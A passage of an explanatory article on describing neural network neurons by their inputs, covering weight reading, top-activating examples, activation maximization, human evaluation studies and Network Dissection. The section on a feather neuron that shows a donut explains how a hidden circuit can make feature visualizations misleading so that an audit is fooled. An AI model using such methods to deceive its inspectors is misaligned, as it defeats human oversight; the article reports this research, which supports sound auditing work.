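# Describing a neuron by the inputs it responds to instead of by its weights

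## What a neuron computes, and why its weights stop being readable

An artificial neural network is a program that turns an input, such as a photograph or a passage of text, into an output, such as a label or a guess at the next word. It is made of neurons, also called units, which are small calculations that each take in a list of numbers and produce one number. A training procedure, not a programmer, sets the rule each neuron follows by adjusting its weights, the numbers that determine how strongly each input raises or lowers the neuron's output.

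There are two ways to describe what a neuron in a trained network does. A weight-level description lists the neuron's weights, while an input-based description names the inputs on which it gives a large output, such as curves or French text. The weights determine what the neuron does with any input, but Gerstner and Schütze (2026), in *GLUScope*, a paper on a tool for inspecting language models, judge that input-based analyses are possibly the most common kind of neuron research. The reasons are easiest to see in a network small enough to describe both ways.

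### The calculation inside one neuron

A neuron computes

a = f(w·x + b)

Here x is the list of inputs and w is the list of weights, one per input. The product w·x is the sum of every input multiplied by its weight. The bias b is a constant added to that sum. Rumelhart, Hinton and Williams (1986), in *Learning representations by back-propagating errors*, treat it as the weight on an extra input that always equals 1, and point out that it acts as a threshold with the sign reversed. With b = −2, the weighted inputs must add up to more than 2 for the total to be positive. The neuron then applies a nonlinear function f, called the activation function, to the total. A common choice, ReLU, replaces negative totals with zero and leaves positive ones unchanged. The result, a, is the neuron's activation, and a neuron fires when its activation is large.

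Neurons are arranged in layers. The first layer receives the raw input, the second receives the activations of the first, and so on up to the output. The layers between the input and the output are hidden, in the sense that the task specifies what the output should be but not what their neurons should respond to, which is determined by training.

Without the function f, there would be no point in stacking layers. Two layers with weight matrices W₁ and W₂ and no f would compute W₂(W₁x), which equals (W₂W₁)x, the output of a single layer. The nonlinearity of f keeps the layers from collapsing into one, and it is also a large part of why a reader cannot follow the weights through them.

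### Hinton's family trees

The 1986 paper by Rumelhart and colleagues made backpropagation widely known. This training method works out how much each weight contributed to the network's error and changes that weight accordingly. One of the paper's demonstrations was a small network that learned the relationships in two families. Hinton (1986) described this network at greater length in *Learning Distributed Representations of Concepts*.

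The two families, one English and one Italian, have twelve members each, and their family trees have the same structure. Twelve relationship words (father, aunt, nephew and so on) yield 104 true statements of the form "Colin has aunt Jennifer". The network was given the first name and the relationship and had to supply the last name. It had 24 input units for people, one per person, and 12 for relationships. To ask about Colin's aunts, Hinton set Colin's unit and the "has-aunt" unit to 1 and every other input to 0. The person inputs fed six hidden units, the relationship inputs fed six others, and the signals then passed through two more hidden layers to 24 output units, again one per person. The input coding contains no information about who is related to whom, so Colin's unit is no more like his sister's than like an Italian grandfather's.

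After training on 100 of the 104 statements, Hinton drew the weights from the 24 people to the six hidden units. He drew each unit's weights as a panel of 24 rectangles, white for positive weights and black for negative ones, with the area showing the size. The English people filled the top row, with their Italian counterparts directly underneath. Three of the panels were easy to interpret, and each showed a unit encoding a property that appears nowhere in the input. Unit 1 separated the English from the Italians, which most of the other units did not encode. Unit 2 encoded generation, with intermediate activity for the middle one. Unit 6 encoded which branch of the family a person belonged to.

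Hinton was surprised that no unit encoded a person's sex. He suggested this was probably because each of the twelve relationship words already fixes the sex of the answer (an aunt is always a woman), so the sex of the person in the question adds nothing. The panels for the relationship words support this explanation, since one of those six units did nothing except predict the sex of the answer.

The descriptions also fit how the network behaved. Hinton trained it twice from different random starting weights and tested it each time on the four statements left out of training. One run got all four right and the other got three. A network that had only memorised pairs of names would have done badly on these, but one that represents Colin as "English, youngest generation, this branch" can use those features to complete statements it hasn't seen.

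Even in this example, neither paper interprets units 3, 4 and 5, which make up half of the panels. The weights were also legible partly because Hinton deliberately made them easier to interpret by shrinking them all by 0.2% after every training step, a practice known as weight decay. A weight then stays large only if the training error keeps pushing it back up, so its final size shows how useful it is. Hinton ran 1,500 passes through the data with weight decay to get the drawing, although the network reached negligible error in 573 passes without it.

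But the drawing was readable mainly because each weight connected to the input for one named person, and only one person's input was on at a time. When Colin's input is 1 and the other 23 are 0, the sum w·x + b reduces to Colin's weight plus the bias. So the picture of a unit's 24 weights is also a complete table of its responses to all 24 people, and in this layer describing a unit by its weights is the same as describing it by its inputs. Hinton used both vocabularies, calling the weights the unit's "receptive field" in the space of people. The paper also suggests that one can list the people for whom a unit is active instead of claiming that its activity means "old". That avoids questions about whether the network understands what "old" means.

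### Filters that look like pictures, and the layers behind them

In image networks, the first layer's weights are still readable. Its inputs are pixels, which have positions and colours, so the weights can be laid out the same way and viewed as a picture. In a convolutional network, the usual design for images, a neuron's weights form a small grid, or filter, that slides across the image and gives an activation at each position. (The whole sliding channel counts as one neuron here.) Fleuret's *Looking at parameters* shows the 32 first-layer filters of LeNet, a small network that reads handwritten digits. Each filter has 5 × 5 = 25 weights, and when drawn as greyscale squares, the filters look like edges at various angles. *Visualizing Higher-Layer Features of a Deep Network* (Erhan, Bengio and colleagues, 2009) reports the same pattern in earlier work, with stroke detectors in networks trained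 on digits and edge detectors in networks trained on patches of natural scenes.

A picture of a first-layer neuron's weights also shows what the neuron responds to. Among all image patches x of a fixed overall strength ρ, the one that excites the neuron most is a scaled copy of its weights, as Erhan and colleagues note. The sum w·x equals ‖w‖ρ cos θ, where ‖w‖ is the length of the weight vector and θ is the angle between the weights and the patch. The sum is therefore largest when θ is zero, which means the patch and the weights point in the same direction.

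This stops working one layer further up. A filter in LeNet's second layer has 32 × 5 × 5 = 800 weights, which apply to the outputs of the 32 first-layer filters. Fleuret displays each filter as a row of 32 small grey squares and remarks that these are harder to interpret. In *Visualizing Weights*, Voss, Cammarata and colleagues (2021) tried to read such weights in InceptionV1, a much larger image classifier, and their article is a good guide to the difficulties.

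The most basic problem with reading a neuron's weights is that they connect it to other units whose roles are also unknown. Voss and colleagues compare the weights to the machine instructions of a compiled program, which are complete and exact but hard to understand until the reader works out what each variable holds. A strong weight from unit 203 is informative only to a reader who knows what unit 203 responds to, and tracing unit 203's own weights leads to more units with the same problem. Voss and colleagues addressed this by attaching to every neuron an image that excites it and then reading the weights between the images, so their descriptions of the weights depend on first describing neurons by their inputs.

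Voss and colleagues find it useful to multiply the weights through the unnamed units, all the way down to something with a name, but the nonlinearities can make the result badly wrong. Suppose one hidden neuron computes ReLU(x), another computes ReLU(−x), and an output neuron adds the two. The output is the absolute value of x, but multiplying the weights along each path and adding gives 1 × 1 + 1 × (−1) = 0, as if x had no influence. The same thing happens in InceptionV1 with neurons that detect boundaries between finely textured and smooth regions. These neurons fire whichever side the fine texture is on. Fine texture in a given place excites them through one route in the network and inhibits them through another, and the two cancel in the multiplied-out weights. Erhan and colleagues had raised the same objection to an older technique that described a second-layer unit as a weighted blend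 of first-layer filters. That technique bypasses the nonlinearities, which may be an important part of the model, and there is no principled way to choose how many filters to keep.

The remaining obstacle is the large number of weights. Voss and colleagues mostly looked at a neuron's largest weights, because the long tail of small ones is impractical to inspect. They did not know how much of a neuron's behaviour depends on those small weights.

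### Reading the responses instead

Suppose a neuron deep in an image network has just three inputs, from units 17, 203 and 388 of the layer below. A real neuron would have far more. The weights are 0.9, −1.4 and 0.6, the bias is −0.2, and f is ReLU. This fully specifies the neuron's own arithmetic, but we can't tell from it what the neuron is for. Next, we show the network six pictures and record what happens.

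| Picture | Units 17, 203, 388 | w·x + b | Activation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bicycle | 2.0, 0.1, 1.5 | 2.36 | 2.36 |
| Wagon wheel | 1.8, 0.0, 1.2 | 2.14 | 2.14 |
| Ferris wheel | 1.5, 0.2, 1.4 | 1.71 | 1.71 |
| Dinner plate | 0.3, 1.1, 0.4 | −1.23 | 0 |
| Dog on grass | 0.1, 0.6, 0.2 | −0.83 | 0 |
| Brick wall | 0.0, 0.9, 0.7 | −1.04 | 0 |

"Spoked wheels" is a reasonable guess at what the neuron responds to, and the plate is evidence against "anything round". A reader can make this guess from the first and last columns alone, without knowing the weights or what units 17, 203 and 388 do. This would be no harder if the neuron had eight thousand inputs instead of three.

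The table gives the neuron's activation on only six images, whereas its three weights and bias, together with the weights of the layers below, determine its activation on every possible image. The table doesn't rule out that a seventh picture, an open umbrella seen from underneath, would produce an activation of 3, which would make "lines radiating from a centre" a better description. Testing more pictures helps, but testing all of them is infeasible, because there are about 10²³⁶ possible images of 28 by 28 pixels even in pure black and white. Hinton's table of responses was complete with 24 entries, but any table for a modern network is a sample, so a description based on it is a hypothesis that the next input may contradict.

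Neuroscientists have always had to work without the weights. Voss and colleagues point out that even a full map of a brain's connections would show only which neurons connect, not how strong each connection is or whether it excites or inhibits. So physiologists put an electrode next to a cell, varied what the animal saw, and recorded what made the cell fire. They came to call the part of the visual field that affects a cell, together with the pattern there that it responds to best, the cell's receptive field. According to *The life of the cortical column*, David Hubel and Torsten Wiesel spent hours in 1958 showing spots to a cell in a cat's visual cortex without getting a response, until they inserted a slide into the apparatus and the cell "went off like a machine gun". They concluded that such cells respond to lines at particular angles, as *Wider Than the Sky* recounts. A year later Jerome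 Lettvin and colleagues reported that each of five classes of cell in the frog's retina responded to its own specific pattern. The physiologist Horace Barlow wrote in *Pattern Recognition and the Responses of Sensory Neurons* (1969) that he hardly believed this claim at first. By 1972 he had turned the approach into a "neuron doctrine" for perception. One of its five "dogmas", reproduced in Information Philosopher's *Horace Barlow*, is that the sensory system represents a stimulus as completely as it can with as few active neurons as possible. Hinton's 1986 paper cites Barlow for the extreme view that a single neuron stands for a whole concept, and contrasts it with the opposite extreme, in which a concept is a pattern of activity over a large part of the cortex.

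In *Letting the Neural Code Speak*, Lad, Franke and colleagues (2026) used a language model to write plain-English descriptions of what excites and suppresses 438 neurons in V1, an early visual area of the macaque brain, and 205 in V4, a later one. They then generated new images from the descriptions. For 96.1% of the V4 neurons, images made from the "excites" descriptions scored above the 95th percentile of responses to natural images, compared with about 10% for random images. These responses came from a computer model fitted to the monkeys' neurons, not from the monkeys themselves.

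### Neurons in a language model

Current language models use an architecture called the transformer, and its neurons need some extra vocabulary. A transformer splits text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and keeps a running list of numbers for each token. This list is the residual stream. It starts as a vector that stands for the token itself, and every layer adds to it:

new stream = old stream + attention output + MLP output

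The attention block brings in information from other tokens. The MLP (multilayer perceptron) block, also called the feed-forward layer, contains the neurons and works on one token at a time. After the last layer, the model multiplies the stream by an output matrix to get a score for each possible next token.

In the older, plain design, an MLP neuron reads the stream x through one weight vector and writes back through another. It adds the vector

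f(w_in·x) · w_out

to the stream. The first factor is a single number, the activation, and w_out is a fixed direction that this number scales. Many recent models, Llama and OLMo among them, use a gated version with two input vectors:

Swish(w_gate·x) · (w_in·x) · w_out

Swish(z) = z/(1 + e⁻ᶻ) is a smoothed ReLU. It is close to z for large positive z and close to zero for large negative z, but dips slightly below zero in between. *Disentangling MLP Neuron Weights in Vocabulary Space* (Avrahamy, Gur-Arieh and Geva, 2026), part of a recent return to reading weights directly, describes the two input vectors as "readers" from the stream and the output vector as the "writer". In Llama 3.1 8B the stream has 4,096 numbers, so a gated neuron's three vectors have 12,288 weights in total.

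Because a gated neuron multiplies two readings, and either can be negative, it can arrive at the same sign by different routes.

| w_gate·x | w_in·x | Swish(w_gate·x) | Activation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 3 | 1.76 | 5.28 |
| 2 | −3 | 1.76 | −5.28 |
| −2 | 3 | −0.24 | −0.72 |
| −2 | −3 | −0.24 | 0.72 |

Gerstner and Schütze built their tool around these four combinations, and one of their examples shows that weights can mislead even someone who has attached meanings to them. The neuron is in the last layer of OLMo-7B. Its output vector points in the direction that makes the model predict the word "again". Its two input vectors are very similar, and both point the opposite way, towards "minus again". Similar input vectors should give readings of the same sign, so Gerstner and Schütze expected the activation to be positive most of the time. But when they ran the model on about 20 million tokens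 of text, the gate reading was positive and the other negative in 67.7% of cases, which makes the activation negative. In these cases the next word was usually an adverb such as "meanwhile" or "instead", with no obvious link to "again".

The link appeared when both readings were negative, which happened 17.34% of the time. In these cases, the largest activations came where "again" was the right next word or a plausible one, as after "once". If the stream already leans towards "again", both readers return negative numbers, their product is positive, and the neuron pushes "again" up further. A list of the neuron's largest positive activations would not have shown this, because the strongest ones occur when both readings are positive, and Gerstner and Schütze found no obvious pattern there. The weights specified the neuron completely, but they didn't show which streams real text produces, or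 how often.

The residual stream also makes weights hard to read, even when both ends of a connection have names. *Characterizing interference weights in a tiny language model*, a 2026 article in the Transformer Circuits Thread, studies a one-layer transformer with a vocabulary of 4,096 tokens and a residual stream of only 256 numbers. Multiplying out the matrices gives the direct weight from any input token to any predicted token. The largest such weight from the token "IN" (as in ACETYLCHOLINE) leads to "utions", which never follows "IN" in the training data. The directions for 4,096 tokens have to overlap in 256 dimensions, so strengthening a useful connection can also strengthen useless ones. For a component that responds to Chinese text, however, the largest weights were sensible and helpful. Because the size of a weight alone does not distinguish the two cases, the article measured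 each weight's effect on real text.

Single neurons are worth describing, even though the stream they read from is such a blend, because the function f acts on each neuron separately. If we rotated the residual stream, so that each of its numbers became a mixture of the old ones, and adjusted every weight that reads from it or writes to it to match, the model would behave exactly as before. So there is no particular reason to expect the 812th number in the stream to mean anything. Inside the MLP block, however, a rotation before f can lose information. For example, if two neurons have totals of 1 and −1 before f, ReLU turns them into 1 and 0. If we first rotate the pair by 45 degrees, the totals become 0 and −1.41, and ReLU turns them into 0 and 0, which no later rotation can turn back into 1 and 0.

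In *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026) follow earlier work in calling a set of coordinates with this property a privileged basis. They looked for small sets of components that could explain how Llama 3.1 8B makes verbs agree with their subjects. Sets of individual MLP neuron activations were about 100 times smaller than sets of MLP output coordinates, to which no such function is applied. The researchers hypothesize that the privileged basis explains the difference. A privileged basis makes training more likely to align meaningful properties with single neurons but does not guarantee it, and many neurons are polysemantic, meaning they respond to several seemingly unrelated things.

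## The cat-face neuron of 2012: finding and constructing the inputs that excite a unit

Nobody can run an image network on every possible image, so describing one of its neurons by its inputs requires choosing which images to look at. One option is to rank the images in a dataset by how strongly they excite the neuron and look at the top ones. Another is to construct an image that excites the neuron as much as possible. In *Building High-level Features Using Large Scale Unsupervised Learning*, Le, Ranzato and colleagues (2011) used both methods on a large network trained at Google. They found a neuron that responds to cat faces, and presented the work at a conference in 2012.

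### Ten million video frames

Le and colleagues wanted to know whether a network could develop a face detector without anyone labelling which images contain faces. They took one 200-by-200-pixel colour frame from each of 10 million YouTube videos. Faces were not especially common in these frames. A standard face-detection program found them in fewer than 3% of 100,000 small patches sampled from the frames.

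The network was an autoencoder, trained to reproduce its own input. Training reduced the squared difference between each input and its reconstruction, plus 0.1 times the activity of "pooling" units, each of which summarises a small group of neurons. The pooling term tends to put neurons with similar responses in the same group. Neither term refers to faces, cats or any other category. The network had nine layers and 1 billion trainable weights, compared with about 10 million in other large networks of the time, and training took three days on 1,000 machines.

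Le and colleagues looked for a face neuron using 37,000 test images, of which 13,026 were faces and the rest were random objects. They tested every neuron as a face detector by trying 20 thresholds between its lowest and highest activation, counting each image that pushed its activation above the threshold as a face, and keeping the best accuracy.

| Detector | Accuracy on faces |
|---|---|
| Always answering "no face" | 64.8% |
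| Best neuron in the same network with random weights | 67.0% |
| Best neuron in the first layer | 71.0% |
| Best neuron after training without face images | 72.5% |
| Best of 100,000 image patches used as filters | 74.0% |
| Best neuron in the trained network | 81.7% |

The row for random weights shows how much accuracy comes from picking the best of many neurons at the best of 20 thresholds, which would make any network look better. This selection gains only about 2 percentage points over always answering "no face". Much of the rest of the trained network's gain came from the face images in its training set. When Le and colleagues removed every training image in which the detection program found a face, the best neuron did no better than a simple filter.

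They repeated the search with 10,000 cat faces and 18,409 other images. The best cat neuron classified about 75% of the images correctly, compared with 64.8% for always answering "no cat" and about 67% for the best filter. The best neuron for human bodies reached about 77% accuracy.

These preferences are real, but "face neuron" overstates the selectivity of a unit that misclassifies about 6,800 of 37,000 images. Le and colleagues also started with a concept and searched for a neuron that matched it, rather than starting with a neuron and finding out what it responds to. (Later researchers ran searches of this kind over long lists of concepts.) A neuron can be the best face detector in the network and still respond more strongly to something nobody tested, so Le and colleagues also looked for the inputs that excite the neuron most.

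### Ranking a dataset

The top-activating examples of a neuron are the items in a dataset on which its activation is highest. Finding them requires no mathematics, only running the network on every item, recording the neuron's activation, and sorting the items by it. Le and colleagues displayed the 48 test images that most excited the best face neuron and took them as confirmation that the neuron had learned the concept of a face.

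About 35% of those test images were faces, though, a far higher share than in the YouTube frames. The ranking shows that the neuron responds more strongly to faces than to the random objects in the test set, but not whether something else in the frames would have excited it even more. Top examples always depend on the dataset, which later caused trouble with language models too.

Erhan and colleagues had already pointed out other difficulties in 2009. There is no rule for how many examples to keep, and someone still has to work out what the examples have in common. It can also be hard to tell which part of an image matters. If the top images all show dogs on grass, the neuron may respond to the dog, the grass, or only the fur's texture.

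### Constructing an image

Erhan and colleagues argued that there was no need to restrict the search to images in a dataset. They proposed treating it as an optimization problem over all possible images, and named the technique activation maximization. Its usual modern form looks for the image

x* = arg max [a(x) − λR(x)]

Here a(x) is the neuron's activation on image x, and R(x) is a penalty that grows as the image looks less natural. The number λ sets how much the penalty counts. The search then goes as follows:

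1. Fill an image with random pixel values.
2. Run the network on the image and use backpropagation to compute the gradient, which gives, for each pixel, how much the score in brackets would change if that pixel became slightly brighter.
3. Change every pixel a little in the direction that raises the score: x ← x + η∇[a(x) − λR(x)], where η is the step size.
4. Repeat until the score stops rising.

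This is training turned around. Training adjusts the weights to suit the images, while activation maximization leaves the weights fixed and adjusts the image.

The original version had no penalty. After each step, Erhan and colleagues rescaled the image to the average strength of the training images, so the search couldn't raise the activation just by making everything brighter. Le and colleagues also fixed the overall strength. In networks trained on handwritten digits or on patches of natural scenes 12 pixels wide, Erhan and colleagues started the search from nine different random images and, surprisingly, got roughly the same pattern each time for most neurons they tested. With patches 20 pixels wide, the searches no longer converged on one pattern, and Erhan and colleagues suspected that the method had worked only because the data were simple.

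On larger networks, fixing the input's overall strength isn't enough, because the search produces an image full of fine, meaningless noise to which the neuron responds very strongly. We can see how this can happen by taking a neuron that looks at four pixels in a row, with weights 1, 3, 1 and 3, and comparing a striped input with a flat grey one of almost the same overall strength. For the penalty, we can use total variation, which adds up the differences between neighbouring pixels. *Application of Sensitivity Analysis Methods for Studying Neural Network Models* (2025) uses a penalty of this type.

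| Input | Activation | Total variation | Score, λ = 0 | Score, λ = 0.1 | Score, λ = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stripes (0, 1, 0, 1) | 6.0 | 3 | 6.0 | 5.7 | 4.5 |
| Grey (0.7, 0.7, 0.7, 0.7) | 5.6 | 0 | 5.6 | 5.6 | 5.6 |

Without the penalty, the stripes score highest because of a small unevenness in the weights. A weak penalty doesn't change this, but with a stronger one, grey scores highest. The network is the same in all three columns, so the researcher's choice of λ partly determines which input the neuron appears to respond to most.

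*Feature Visualization* (2017) connects the noise in real networks with adversarial examples, which are images altered to fool a network. Olah, Mordvintsev and Schubert don't fully understand where the noise comes from, but one important source seems to be layers that skip positions or merge neighbouring ones, because these leave a checkerboard pattern in the gradient as it passes back to the pixels.

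### From noise to legible pictures

Much of the later research on activation maximization was about keeping noise out of the generated images. Olah and colleagues arrange the methods on a spectrum by how strongly they restrict the image. At one end, with no restriction, the search finds adversarial examples. At the other, it can only choose among real images, which is the same as ranking a dataset by how strongly each image activates the neuron.

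One moderately restrictive approach is to penalise or blur fine detail, but that also suppresses real edges. Another is to shift, rotate or rescale the image slightly before each step, so that noise that works only at an exact position no longer excites the neuron, while a real shape still does. The most restrictive approach trains a second network to generate realistic images and searches only among its outputs. Anh Nguyen and colleagues did this in *Synthesizing the preferred inputs for neurons in neural networks* (2016) and wrote that the resulting images "look almost real". But, as Olah and colleagues note, it may be unclear which parts of the picture come from the neuron and which come from the generator.

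Their own method mostly avoids a learned generator. They optimized each image for 2,560 steps in InceptionV1, also known as GoogLeNet. At each step they shifted the image by up to 16 pixels, rescaled it by up to 5%, rotated it by up to 5 degrees and shifted it again. They also represented the image by its spatial frequencies instead of its pixels, which made the search less likely to build up fine noise. According to Google Research's *Feature Visualization* (2017), a post announcing the article, the pictures they made for every channel progress through the layers from edges to textures, patterns and parts of objects.

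Olah and colleagues argue that constructed images can separate what causes a neuron to fire from what merely tends to appear alongside the cause. If grass has no effect on a dog neuron, the search won't favour images with grass. But a single constructed image can mislead. The image they constructed for one neuron had eyes and downward curves, which suggested the top of a dog's head. They then constructed several images at once, adding a term to the score that rewarded differences between them. Some had no eyes, and one had upward curves, so the neuron seemed to respond mainly to fur. The dataset examples broadly supported this, and included a spoon whose colour and texture resembled dog fur.

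### Testing the pictures on people

A picture that looks meaningful may still tell a reader little about the neuron. One way to find out is to measure whether people who have seen it can predict what the neuron will do. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of the field, defines the "utility" of an explanation as

P(correct prediction with the explanation) − P(correct prediction without it)

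Borowski, Zimmermann and colleagues (2020), in *Exemplary Natural Images Explain CNN Activations Better than State-of-the-Art Feature Visualization*, ran a test of this kind on InceptionV1. In each trial, a participant had to pick which of two photographs strongly excited a unit. To help, the screen showed nine reference images that produced high activation in the unit and nine that produced low activation. In some trials the reference images were constructed with the method of Olah and colleagues, and in others they were photographs from the dataset.

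With constructed images, the ten participants in the main experiment chose correctly 82% of the time (±4). With photographs, which Borowski and colleagues had included only as a baseline, they scored 92% (±2) and were more confident and about 3.7 seconds faster. Without reference images they scored close to the 50% expected from guessing, so constructed images improved accuracy by roughly 30 points and photographs by roughly 40. In a second experiment with 23 people, the gap was wider, with 72% correct for constructed images and 91% for photographs. People with experience of such networks did no better than others, and participants did not do significantly better on units hand-picked for clear visualizations than on random ones.

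Photographs may have had an unfair advantage, since the two test images were also photographs. Borowski and colleagues reply that the aim is usually to explain what a network does with natural images. That seems right for most uses, but constructed images might still be better for predicting responses to unusual inputs. The researchers also chose test images from the extremes of each unit's range to make the task as easy as possible, so 82% is closer to an upper limit than to a typical score.

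*How Well do Feature Visualizations Support Causal Understanding of CNN Activations?* (Zimmermann, 2021) tested the claim about causes more directly. If constructed images isolate what makes a unit fire, people who have seen them should be able to predict how covering part of a photograph, such as a dog's head, changes the unit's activation. Participants predicted correctly 68% (±4) of the time after seeing constructed images, compared with 60% (±3) with no reference images. Constructed images gave no substantial advantage over simpler alternatives such as dataset examples.

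All of this concerned one network from 2014. Zimmermann, Klein and Brendel (2023), in *Scale Alone Does not Improve Mechanistic Interpretability in Vision Models*, asked whether newer and larger vision models are easier to interpret. There were two reasons to expect this: a larger network has more units, so each might represent only one thing, and models trained on more data had come to make more human-like decisions. They compared nine models, which had between 6.8 million weights (GoogLeNet) and 89 million (ConvNeXt-B, 2022) and were trained on 1 million to 400 million images. More than 1,900 online workers gave over 130,000 answers about 767 randomly chosen units, in the same two-photograph task.

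Scale made no practical difference. With photographs as references, people scored about 80% on every model, and they scored lower on ConvNeXt and the vision transformer (which applies the architecture of language models to images) than on GoogLeNet. Photographs helped more than constructed images on every model. A network trained to resist adversarial examples gave clearer constructed images than an ordinary one, as one would expect if the noise and the adversarial examples are related, but photographs were still far more helpful.

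Zimmermann and colleagues then made the task slightly harder for two of the models by replacing the most extreme photographs with ones from about the 99th percentile of the unit's activations. Scores dropped sharply when the references were photographs, and fell almost to chance when they were constructed images. So people had learned to recognise the inputs at the very top of a unit's range, but this told them little about inputs just below it. The units' activations tapered off smoothly, without a separate cluster at the top, so the harder photographs probably didn't involve a different kind of behaviour.

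### A feather neuron that shows a donut

Geirhos, Zimmermann and colleagues (2023) showed in *Don't trust your eyes* that constructed images can be entirely misleading about what a unit responds to. Their method relies on a small classifier that can tell whether a network is processing a photograph or an image under construction. The classifier works because the search starts from random noise and never passes through anything that looks like a photograph.

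They took a unit F in the last layer of InceptionV1 that responds to feathers, and a unit D that responds to donuts. They added a classifier unit E, which outputs 1 for a photograph and 0 for a constructed image, and wired the three together. With k as a very large number, the circuit amounts to

B = ReLU(D − kE)

C = ReLU(F − k(1 − E))

A = B + C

On a photograph, E is 1, so B is zero and A behaves like the feather unit. During activation maximization, E is 0, so C is zero and A behaves like the donut unit. Anyone who visualizes A sees a donut, although A doesn't respond to donuts in photographs. Geirhos and colleagues put such circuits on every unit in the last layer and could make the units' visualizations show anything, including the Mona Lisa. The network's accuracy on photographs fell only from 69.1% to 68.7%. In another network, a different method made the visualizations of all 512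 units in one layer nearly identical, without changing accuracy.

This proves that a network's behaviour on natural images doesn't determine its visualizations. It doesn't prove that visualizations of ordinary networks are wrong, since someone had to build the circuit. The result matters most for audits, where a company might want to hide something from an inspector. An inspector who examined the architecture would see the added parts, but *Manipulating Feature Visualizations with Gradient Slingshots* (Bareeva, Höhne and colleagues, 2024) shows how to falsify visualizations without changing the architecture, and proposes a defence.

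Geirhos and colleagues next looked for a similar problem in an unaltered InceptionV1. If a constructed "cat" image shows how the network recognises cats, it should excite much the same intermediate units as a photograph of a cat. They measured this similarity in each layer, on a scale where 1 is the similarity between two photographs of the same class and 0 is the similarity between photographs of different classes. The constructed images scored close to 0 through the first two thirds of the network, and the similarity rose only in the last third. In the earlier layers, a constructed cat had no more in common with photographs of cats than with photographs of pizzas. I find this more worrying than the donut, because nobody had tampered with the network.

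Geirhos and colleagues also proved a general limit on how well a unit's extreme images can predict its activation on other images. Suppose the activation ranges from 0 to 10, and we know exactly which images give 0 and which give 10. If we guess 5 for any other image, we are never off by more than 5. No method of predicting from the extreme images can guarantee a smaller error, even if we know that the function is a neural network, because another network could have the same extremes and behave differently everywhere else.

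But this concerns what can be guaranteed, and Borowski's participants did much better than chance with constructed images, so the units in trained networks must be more regular than in the worst case, at least near the top of their activation range. Real images have the advantage of being available at every level of activation, though Geirhos and colleagues note that others have found ways to manipulate dataset examples as well. They advise using constructed images to form hypotheses and something else to confirm them.

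### Constructed inputs in 2025 and 2026

Noise is still a problem. *Probing the Probes* (2025) reports that simple optimization still often produces fine-grained artifacts like those in adversarial examples. Görgün, Schiele and Fischer (2025), in *VITAL*, find that even the refined methods give repetitive patterns on modern networks. Their method therefore collects real images that excite the neuron, records how activations in earlier layers are distributed on those images, and constructs an image with similar distributions instead of one that maximizes the neuron's activation. It also gives more weight to the activations that contribute to the target neuron, so that the grass behind an animal doesn't end up in a picture of its beak. Participants in a human study found the results easier to understand than those of earlier methods. However, the constructed image depends on a set of top-activating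 examples, so it is no longer an independent check on them.

*DEXTER* (2025) goes further towards realism by using a ready-made image generator to produce pictures that excite chosen neurons. Görgün and colleagues repeat the old objection that nobody can tell which parts of such a picture come from the network under study rather than from the generator.

Even a recognisable picture may excite a unit for unfamiliar reasons. *Feature Visualization Recovers Known Cortical Selectivity from TRIBE v2* (2026) applied activation maximization to a computer model that predicts human brain responses. The constructed image excited the model's face area about four times as strongly as a portrait photograph did. According to the paper, this shows only that the search found a point that photographs can't reach, not that the model treats the image as a face in any everyday sense.

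A single image that best excites a unit doesn't show how far the unit's preference extends or how abruptly it can stop. *Stretching Beyond the Obvious* (2025) examined both for 12 output units of an image classifier, starting from photographs that strongly excited them. It found images close to each photograph that silenced the unit, and others with very different pixels that kept it firing at the same level.

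Some studies have checked constructed images against something other than the search that made them, with encouraging results. In *Visualizing and Controlling Cortical Responses Using Voxel-Weighted Activation Maximization* (2025), images optimized for face-selective regions in a model of the human visual system contained eyes and mouths. Optimized images also activated the regions they targeted in real brain scans.

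Lad and colleagues combined ranking and construction in a study of macaque neurons, in a way that fits Geirhos's advice. For each neuron, they ranked 1.2 million photographs and had a language model write a description from the 15 most exciting and 15 least exciting. They then tested the description by generating images from it. A wrong description can fail this test, whereas activation maximization always returns some image. The test exposed a weakness in V1, where images meant to suppress a neuron worked for only 56% of neurons, compared with 97.6% in V4. This may be because the fine visual detail that V1 responds to is hard to put into words.

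## Units of a scene classifier: labelling neurons from a list of concepts

Le and colleagues picked a concept, such as cat faces, and searched a network for the neuron that detected it best. In *Network Dissection*, Bau, Zhou and colleagues (2017) automated this search. They scored every neuron in a layer against a list of more than a thousand concepts and labelled it with the one that fitted best, so nobody had to look at the images that activated it most and guess what they had in common. However, every description had to come from the list, and much of the later work tries to get around that restriction.

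One of the networks they studied most closely was AlexNet, an image classifier with five convolutional layers. This copy was trained to classify photographs by the kind of place they show, such as a kitchen or a coast.

### How a unit gets its label

The method needs images in which people have marked where each concept appears. Bau and colleagues merged five existing datasets into Broden, which has 1,197 concepts of six kinds: scenes, objects, parts of objects, materials, textures and colours. Scene and texture labels cover a whole image, while most others apply to individual pixels. One pixel can have several labels, so a pixel on a black cat's leg counts as "cat", "leg" and "black".

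The procedure for each unit is as follows:

1. Run the network on every Broden image and record the unit's activation at every position.
2. Find the threshold that the activation exceeds at only 0.5% of positions across the dataset.
3. Stretch each activation map to the size of its image and keep the pixels above the threshold. These pixels are the unit's mask, M.
4. Compare the mask with the region L that carries each concept's label, using the intersection over union (IoU).
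5. Label the unit with the concept that has the highest IoU, as long as this is above 0.04.

For unit k and concept c, the formula is

IoU(k, c) = Σ |Mₖ(x) ∩ L_c(x)| / Σ |Mₖ(x) ∪ L_c(x)|

where the sums run over the images x. The top counts the pixels that are in both the mask and the concept's region, and the bottom counts those in at least one of them.

Suppose the dataset had only 100,000 pixels. The mask would then contain 500 of them, and the scores might look like this:

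| Concept | Labelled pixels | Shared with the mask | In either | IoU |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lamp | 700 | 200 | 1,000 | 0.20 |
| Lampshade | 100 | 60 | 540 | 0.11 |
| Ceiling | 20,000 | 300 | 20,200 | 0.015 |

"Ceiling" shares the most pixels with the mask, but nearly all ceiling pixels lie outside it, so the unit gets the label "lamp".

The 0.04 cut-off is lenient. If the mask and the concept each cover 500 pixels, 39 shared pixels are enough to pass (39/961 = 0.041), even though 92% of the mask lies outside the concept. Some mismatch is unavoidable, because a coarse activation map stretched over a detailed image has blurry edges. Bau and colleagues report that moving the cut-off changes how many units get labels, but not how networks rank by that number.

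### What the layers contain

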